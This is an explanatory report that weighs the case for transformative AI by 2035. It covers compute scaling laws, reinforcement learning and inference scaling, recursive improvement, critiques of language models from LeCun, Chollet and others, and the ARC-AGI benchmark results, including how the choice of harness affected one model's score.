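# Transformative AI by 2035: The Case from Compute Scaling and Recursive Improvement

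## What does transformative AI by 2035 mean, and what is the case for it?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence capable of changing society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has done this yet, and experts disagree by decades about when one might. Here, a "short timeline" is a forecast that TAI will arrive by 2035. Most arguments for a short timeline rest on two mechanisms. Companies can train and run AI with more and more computation, and they can use AI to do the research that improves AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next.

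Zershaaneh Qureshi examined both mechanisms, and the objections to each, in *Pathways to Short TAI Timelines*, a 140-page report that the research organisation Convergence Analysis published in early 2025. The report considered a ten-year window, of which about nine years remain as of October 2026. In *Published report*, an online overview of the report, Qureshi (2025) argues that a short timeline is plausible but puts no probability on it, so someone who thinks the chance is one in ten could agree.

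### The milestone and its neighbours

An early definition of the term came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. On the rough one, AI is transformative if it sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Under the detailed version, a technology qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

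- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

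The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. An AI industry that mattered as much as smartphones would fall well short of it. Readers tend to underestimate the bar, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

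Karnofsky's rough definition is about impact, so AI counts as transformative once it sets off the transition. Qureshi's is about capability, so TAI arrives when the first system able to transform society exists in a laboratory, whatever happens to it afterwards. Suppose a company trains such a system in 2034 and the economy takes another fifteen years to absorb it. TAI came in 2034 by the capability definition, which is inside the window, but later by the impact definition. This report uses the capability definition, so slow adoption, which has its own section, delays the transformation without delaying TAI. The drawback is that nobody can directly test whether a system is "capable of transforming society". Karnofsky's detailed conditions help with this, since an economist could try to check at least the one about jobs and wages.

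Several related terms describe how capable a system is relative to people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The paper defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field, for example tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years. Human-level machine intelligence, which surveys usually call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), falls somewhere between the two, and its definition also varies. Karnofsky quoted a version that requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

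Karnofsky meant TAI to be less restrictive than the other definitions he quoted. Almost anything that met them would count as transformative, but a system could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. His example is AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but that might be of little use elsewhere. Convergence's *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* uses TAI as its milestone partly because the concept does not depend on any specific form of AI.

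The inference from AGI to TAI is less secure than it was in 2016, because some people now use "AGI" for much less capable systems. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said AGI already exists. The sample is small, but if those respondents are right, AGI can exist without anything like an industrial revolution having followed yet.

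Expert forecasts of advanced AI can differ by half a century depending on how it is defined. In late 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to every occupation being automatable until 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The previous survey found a gap of more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

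"Short timeline" has the same problem on a smaller scale. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* uses the phrase to mean that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, which is a different milestone from transformative AI and a much earlier date than 2035.

### Quantities the argument uses

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. An informal comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

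Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, which uses compute every time someone asks for an answer. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of the inference needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023.

Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. These factors are uncertain, and errors in them compound. Another estimate they cite puts algorithmic gains at sixfold a year, twice the figure they use, and that difference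 would grow to a factor of 512 over nine years.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take, not how long the model runs. The time horizon rose from about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, according to Summarised Essays' *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a condensed version of a post by Anthropic, which makes both models.

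The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Different models are evaluated on different benchmarks, so Epoch uses the overlaps to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The unit has no natural meaning, and the index is useful mainly for comparing how fast scores rise in different periods.

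### The compute route

Compute scaling means improving AI by using more compute. According to Qureshi, the argument that this will lead to TAI by 2035 comes down to two claims. The first is that compute will remain the main driver of progress in large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text) until TAI is reached, and that no other input will become a serious bottleneck. The second is that the compute available for training the leading models will grow fast enough to train TAI by 2035.

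Past trends give both claims some support. More compute has so far improved performance regularly enough for researchers to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to Genewein and colleagues.

This route requires both claims to be true, so a sceptic needs to refute only one. The first could fail if high-quality data runs out, or if language models lack some kind of generality that requires a new approach. Training that rewards the right abilities could also prove hard to design, and some of those abilities might depend on having a body, real or virtual. The second claim could fail because of limits on chip density, electricity, investment or manufacturing. It could also fail if no single developer gets a large enough share of the world's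 compute, or if governments restrict access to it.

What counts as "fast enough" in the second claim also depends on how much compute TAI takes, which is unknown. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays TAI by about a year. Two people who agree about every trend in chips and spending can therefore have forecasts a decade apart if their guesses at the requirement differ by ten orders of magnitude.

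### The recursive route

Recursive improvement is a feedback loop in which better AI increases the ability to improve AI further. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine, and so on. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes up his argument and applies the term broadly, from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it.

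Qureshi distinguishes direct from indirect feedback loops. In a direct loop, AI systems do the AI research. Once a developer has a system that can replace a human researcher or engineer on most tasks, it can run many copies at once, which multiplies the hours of research. The copies help build a second generation that is better at research, and that generation builds a third. In an indirect loop, the feedback runs through the rest of society. Better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, supplies scientific tools that improve the hardware, or alarms a rival government into spending more. Indirect loops are already operating, most visibly in investment. Qureshi expects a direct loop to stall without them, because automated researchers still need chips, electricity and the money to pay for both.

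Granting that a direct loop starts at some point, whether it brings TAI by 2035 turns on four questions: how fast the feedback makes progress run, how long it lasts, when it starts, and how far away TAI is at that moment. Qureshi gives no formula for combining the answers, but simple arithmetic shows how they trade off. Measure distance in years of progress at today's rate. Let *D* be the distance to TAI from now, *s* the factor by which the loop speeds progress up, and *L* the number of years it runs before 2035 ends. With nine years left, and ordinary progress before and after the loop, TAI arrives in time if

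*D* ≤ 9 + (*s* − 1) × *L*

The starting date affects *L*, because a loop that begins in four years can run for at most five years before the 2035 deadline. If that loop triples the pace of progress until 2035, the total by then is 19 years' worth of progress at today's rate. If the speedup ends after two years, the total is 13. A weaker loop that raises the pace by 50% for all five years gives 11.5, only 2.5 more than with no loop.

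This bears on one of Qureshi's stronger claims, that if direct recursive improvement begins in the next few years, it is hard to argue that TAI would not follow by 2035. That seems right if TAI is ten or twelve years away at the present pace. If it is thirty years away, recursive improvement would have to both start early and speed up progress a great deal. Forecasters are not confident of such a large speed-up. In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in 2018–2024, or three times as fast. Superforecasters, who are generalists with good track records, gave 8%.

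However, the loop may not have to accelerate progress. The formula assumes that ordinary progress continues, which sceptics of compute scaling deny. If scaling stalled in four years and nothing replaced it, the total by 2035 would be four years' worth of progress at today's pace. A loop just strong enough to restore that pace would bring the total back to nine years' worth. Qureshi similarly argues that exponential growth in capabilities is probably unnecessary, and that a one-time step up, or help in getting past the bottlenecks, might be enough.

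### Why a sceptic has to answer both

Either compute scaling or recursive improvement would be sufficient, so an objection to one does not rule out the other. For example, a shortage of training data could end progress from compute scaling while automated researchers look for methods that need less data. Qureshi builds seven scenarios from such combinations, two of which rely on neither mechanism, and takes their number as a reason for more confidence in short timelines.

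How much a second route raises the chance of TAI depends on whether the two routes would fail for the same reasons. If a sceptic gives each route a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% if they are independent, but only 30% if whatever stops one always stops the other. The true figure is presumably in between, because the routes share inputs. Automated researchers need compute for their experiments, and a power shortage would hurt both routes. Objections that apply to both routes therefore deserve the most attention. One is that language models lack something essential, which would limit what scaling can achieve and could also keep the direct loop from starting. Another is that TAI is very far away.

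A reader of Qureshi's overview asked whether seven "plausible"s add up to a "likely". Qureshi agreed that numbers would help, but had tried to estimate them with a model and found it "wildly sensitive to small changes in the values of each parameter".

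## Why does more compute make AI more capable?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a developer splits a vast amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. With more compute, developers can use more parameters, more tokens or both. Either tends to improve the predictions, by an amount researchers can forecast fairly well.

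The usual measure of error is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 0 would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%. At a loss of 2, the correct token typically gets a probability of *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5%.

### Scaling laws for pretraining

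Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, provided the other inputs were not holding it back. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always divides the loss by the same factor, wherever one starts. For compute *C* the law was

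*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

where *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way of cutting text into tokens. The exponent is very small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. The exponents for parameters and data, 0.076 and 0.095, are small too. The impressive part was the regularity, because the trends showed no sign of bending over more than six orders of magnitude.

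Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide compute between model size and training data, and they advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

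The advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and read off losses from partway through, when the rate was still high. A run planned to be short does better than a long run at the same point, so this method underrated short runs and led Kaplan and colleagues to put too much weight on model size. Most of their models were also much smaller than those in the 2022 study.

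To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, beating Gopher by over seven points.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to their results:

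*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the extra error from having a finite model, and *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the extra error from having finite data. *A* and *B* set the sizes of these errors, while α and β set how fast they shrink. The two errors together make up the reducible error, the only part of the loss that more compute can remove.

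For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.0835 for the model term and 0.1632 for the data term, so the reducible error is 0.247. Raising both inputs tenfold, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, lowers the model term to 0.0382 and the data term to 0.0856, for a total of 0.124. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so halving the reducible error this way takes a hundred times the compute, 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

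This moves the total loss much less, from 1.94 to 1.81. The model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 16.3%, up from 14.4%, and a perfect model would assign it only 18.5%.

The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding. The original paper's source files give β as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other cause, which the original team later confirmed, was a setup mistake that made the fitting procedure stop too early. The corrected fit changes the example as follows.

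| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| *A* and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| *B* and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Reducible error, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible error, 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens | 0.124 | 0.069 |

With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by 56%, and about 50 times the compute would halve it, so the rule of thumb still holds. The floor, *E*, is less certain, because the two estimates of it differ by 0.13, about as much as the hundredfold increase lowers the error in the first column. Both columns also extrapolate far beyond the experiments they are based on.

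The corrected fit implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which matches how Chinchilla was built, whereas the original formula implied about 70. But 20 is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers also pay to run the model, and a smaller one costs less per use. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla ratio, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). Using a higher ratio increases the error only slightly. If a developer has ten times Chinchilla's compute and spends all the extra on data, the corrected constants give a reducible error of 0.114, against 0.104 if parameters and data grow equally, and the model is less than a third the size of the one trained with equal growth.

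### From prediction error to abilities

None of these formulas measures what a model can do. The loss is an average over every token, so the same small drop could come from better guesses about punctuation or from a new ability to do algebra. Chinchilla's results show how loosely loss and ability can be related. It predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a test collection called the Pile, including the part with mathematics problems. On MMLU, though, it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% and Gopher 37%. Some of these reversals may be noise, but a forecaster who knew only the two losses could not have predicted which subjects would be exceptions.

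Long tasks complicate the connection further because they often fail if any one step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a fifty-step task 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 61% of the time. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make a nearly useless system useful, even though earlier gains of the same kind may have barely raised its test score.

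Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and critic of scaling, has proposed a simple version of this for AI agents. He assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. A model with a 50% time horizon of 70 minutes should then succeed at 99% of one-minute tasks, and halving its failure rate would double its horizon. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton and METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task a model can do with 99% reliability, so even converting one measure of ability into another is uncertain.

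In practice, models with lower loss have also been more capable. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each was plainly more capable than the last. Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model got better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on, it also got better at predicting other kinds, though its loss on those was higher by a roughly constant amount. Over a limited range, researchers have also been able to predict benchmark scores from compute. Scores typically rise steeply and then plateau, although Genewein and colleagues note cases where simple laws broke down. This is good evidence that the next hundredfold increase in compute would bring some improvement, but much weaker evidence that it would bring any particular ability, such as running a research project. Some abilities may not come from scaling at all, as the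 next section discusses.

### Two newer ways to spend compute

Since 2024, developers have relied on two further kinds of compute scaling. The relevant form of reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the program marks the answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Inference scaling uses more compute when the model answers a question, mostly by letting it reason for longer.

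Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer chains of reasoning work together. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was not trained with RL to reason, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. With chains of reasoning of equal length, the RL training helped a little. Most of the improvement came from chains about 30 times longer, which the training let the model use well.

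OpenAI published scaling curves for both RL and inference compute when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In both, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times more RL compute. Ord infers that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%.

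He checks this against a later chart on which o1 and its successor o3 together span a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, and accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%. Taken literally, the figures from the two charts imply factors of about 4,000 and 7,000, so 10,000 is a generous rounding, but both charts show a similar pattern. He also checks other benchmarks, on which o1 needed about three times as many reasoning tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts if o3 had ten times the RL compute. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was about the same size, although OpenAI has not published how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

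### Ord's objection

Ord objects that every equal step of progress requires multiplying the compute, so steady improvement depends on exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue forever. He first made this argument about pretraining, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million. He told 80,000 Hours that the industry has managed this once, and that at a third halving "probably it's game over".

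Ord's millionfold increase in compute is much larger than the hundredfold increase in the worked example because he halves the whole loss, while the example halves only the reducible part. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because the floor is 1.69. Ord's figure is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to make models more capable, and so is the hundredfold figure. His point about the shape of the curve does not depend on the number, because on either calculation each successive halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor. At the fourfold yearly growth of the past decade, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

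The objection is stronger for RL, because RL started out using so little compute. Suppose it uses 1% as much as pretraining. Increasing RL compute tenfold then adds only about 9% to the total cost of training, which is small for the gain it brings. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the model already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025 Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by a million.

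Ord also estimates that matching one jump between GPT generations would take a million-fold increase in RL compute. He gets this figure from rough conversions. Two earlier studies suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, and Ord then doubles the orders of magnitude, from three to six, to convert from inference to RL. An error in either step would change the estimate a great deal. But even if the figure were a thousand times too high, the jump would remain out of reach for years.

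That leaves inference scaling, where the cost recurs with every use. According to Ord, the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so making every answer 30 times longer is expensive. In an extreme case, described in *The Price of Progress* (2025), OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 just on running a model for a breakthrough result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person would solve such a task for less than $5, and that his ten-year-old child could do it. He adds that longer reasoning gives a model more time but doesn't make it more intelligent.

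In a February 2026 discussion with Tremlett and his own readers, Ord expected scaling to become perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, but he did not conclude that it was about to stop. He thought RL had room for roughly another hundredfold increase and that a new kind of scaling might turn up. He forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so as of October 2026 it is too early to say whether he was right.

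### Falling prices and better methods

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer and more expensive answers, but argues that the expense is temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

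Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. The savings come from better chips, more concise reasoning, more efficient ways of running models, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it, the price after two years would be $500 at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one.

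Other estimates of the decline are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of thirteenfold a year, averaged over benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and science. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found rates between ninefold and 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score, but Epoch now considers it weak evidence on this question because it does not account for reasoning models. Any estimate based on benchmarks may be too high, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

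Epoch and Ord partly measure different things. Epoch tracks the price of an existing ability, while Ord is worried about the price of the newest ones. *The Price of Progress* reports both trends. The price of reaching a given score has fallen quickly, but the cost of running the benchmarks has stayed flat or risen because newer models are larger and reason for longer. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that, if current trends continue, access to the most capable models will become more expensive and ordinary users will move to cheaper ones. On the capability definition of TAI, the date depends on whether a developer can afford the first such system. Falling prices help with that only indirectly, by letting a fixed budget buy more reasoning. They matter much more for how soon anyone could run many copies of the system.

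In its other reply, about RL itself, Epoch notes that Ord reads his slopes off a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the absolute compute figures, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was so cheap. Epoch also points to a study in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If a method doubled the slope on Ord's charts, the 10,000-fold increase in compute he says is needed would shrink to a hundredfold.

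*The Scaling Paradox* claims that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed for every step by the same factor, so each step still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the one before. A steeper slope would mean that algorithms can change that multiple too. However, the study used far less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the advantage holds at their scale. The factor of 10,000 is therefore best treated as an estimate for OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025, rather than for later methods.

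A different reply is that rising inference costs are not necessarily a bad sign. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that a model may use more compute because it is doing a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more. If a task that takes a human ten hours costs ten times as much in compute as a one-hour task, AI is just as competitive with human labour on both. Ord's worry applies only when the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 did not raise that fraction, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the charts that accompany the argument use invented data, so they don't show how much of the rise in costs comes from larger tasks.

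Cost data could show whether the cost of completing tasks at the edge of a model's ability doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it does, part of the rise in time horizons comes from spending that will eventually make AI too expensive to use for the work. Ord raises this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, but METR had published so little cost data that he could find only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

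More compute could also bring good financial returns even if the returns on technical measures are poor. *The Scaling Paradox* acknowledges this, because a somewhat better model might do far more valuable work. OpenAI has published figures in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year, and suggested that the growth in compute drives the growth in revenue. Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. His explanation is at least as plausible, but even if he is right, OpenAI can keep buying more compute as long as its revenue keeps growing.

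## Do today's models lack something that scaling cannot supply?

More compute will not lead to TAI if today's models lack an essential ability that compute cannot create. Several prominent researchers think they do, but disagree about which ability is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is an understanding of the physical world, François Chollet the ability to adapt to new problems, and Gary Marcus reliability. Others say models cannot learn on the job. Each view implies that models will keep failing at something, so it can be checked against what models have done since. These objections count against a short timeline only if developers also take more than nine years to find what is missing.

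### World models

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. In 2022 he gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it, but GPT-4 answered the question correctly within a year.

The example was a poor one, because many texts do describe tables and the things on them. His broader claim is about what he calls a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action. A system that has one can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at a new company, AMI Labs, as Smith (2025) reported. According to Brown University (2026), in April 2026 he still considered language models essentially a dead end and wanted to train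 on video, audio and other noisy data instead. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, so he has a financial interest in being right, as do the companies that disagree with him.

If he is right, language models should be bad at working out how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions and at planning with that knowledge. The best-known test of this comes from another critic of language models.

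### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet objects that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he published a set of puzzles to measure this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. In a 2024 podcast interview, Chollet called language models a dead end for reaching AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

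He was right about pretraining. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, reports that language models without reasoning training still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of scaling. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3.

The foundation has since released two harder benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but needs more steps of reasoning, and a typical puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not given the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The player has to explore, predict what each action will do and plan, so the games test LeCun's claim as well as Chollet's.

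| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early score | About 20% (winner of the 2020 competition) | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The early scores are not directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.6's, because the competition winners were specialised systems and Claude Opus 4.6 is a general model.

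ARC-AGI-3 also has an unusually severe scoring rule. For each level a model finishes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, with five times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.27%. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, about what they would get for finishing only the tutorial levels inefficiently.

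The human score of 100% means that at least two of the ten untrained people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. The baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* found that this could make one unlucky early choice decisive. The foundation moved the baseline to roughly the median of those who finished. The Decoder had first reported a best launch score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

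Models that do well on the older puzzles can still do poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model from October scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests.

One possible reason is that developers trained on very similar puzzles. A program can check the answers, so a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of them. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The other possible reason is that exploring a game takes abilities that the puzzles never tested. Both may be true, and either would mean that the older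 benchmarks measured something narrower than the ability to adapt.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes its move to the game and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3%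 to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own way of keeping reasoning and summarising. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

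TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol got its score on the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol is still very large, but Astra's last 37 points came from better memory.

The higher score is more informative for forecasting TAI, because a developer would run the first such system with whatever memory worked best, and because the human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves. The lower score instead measures whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down.

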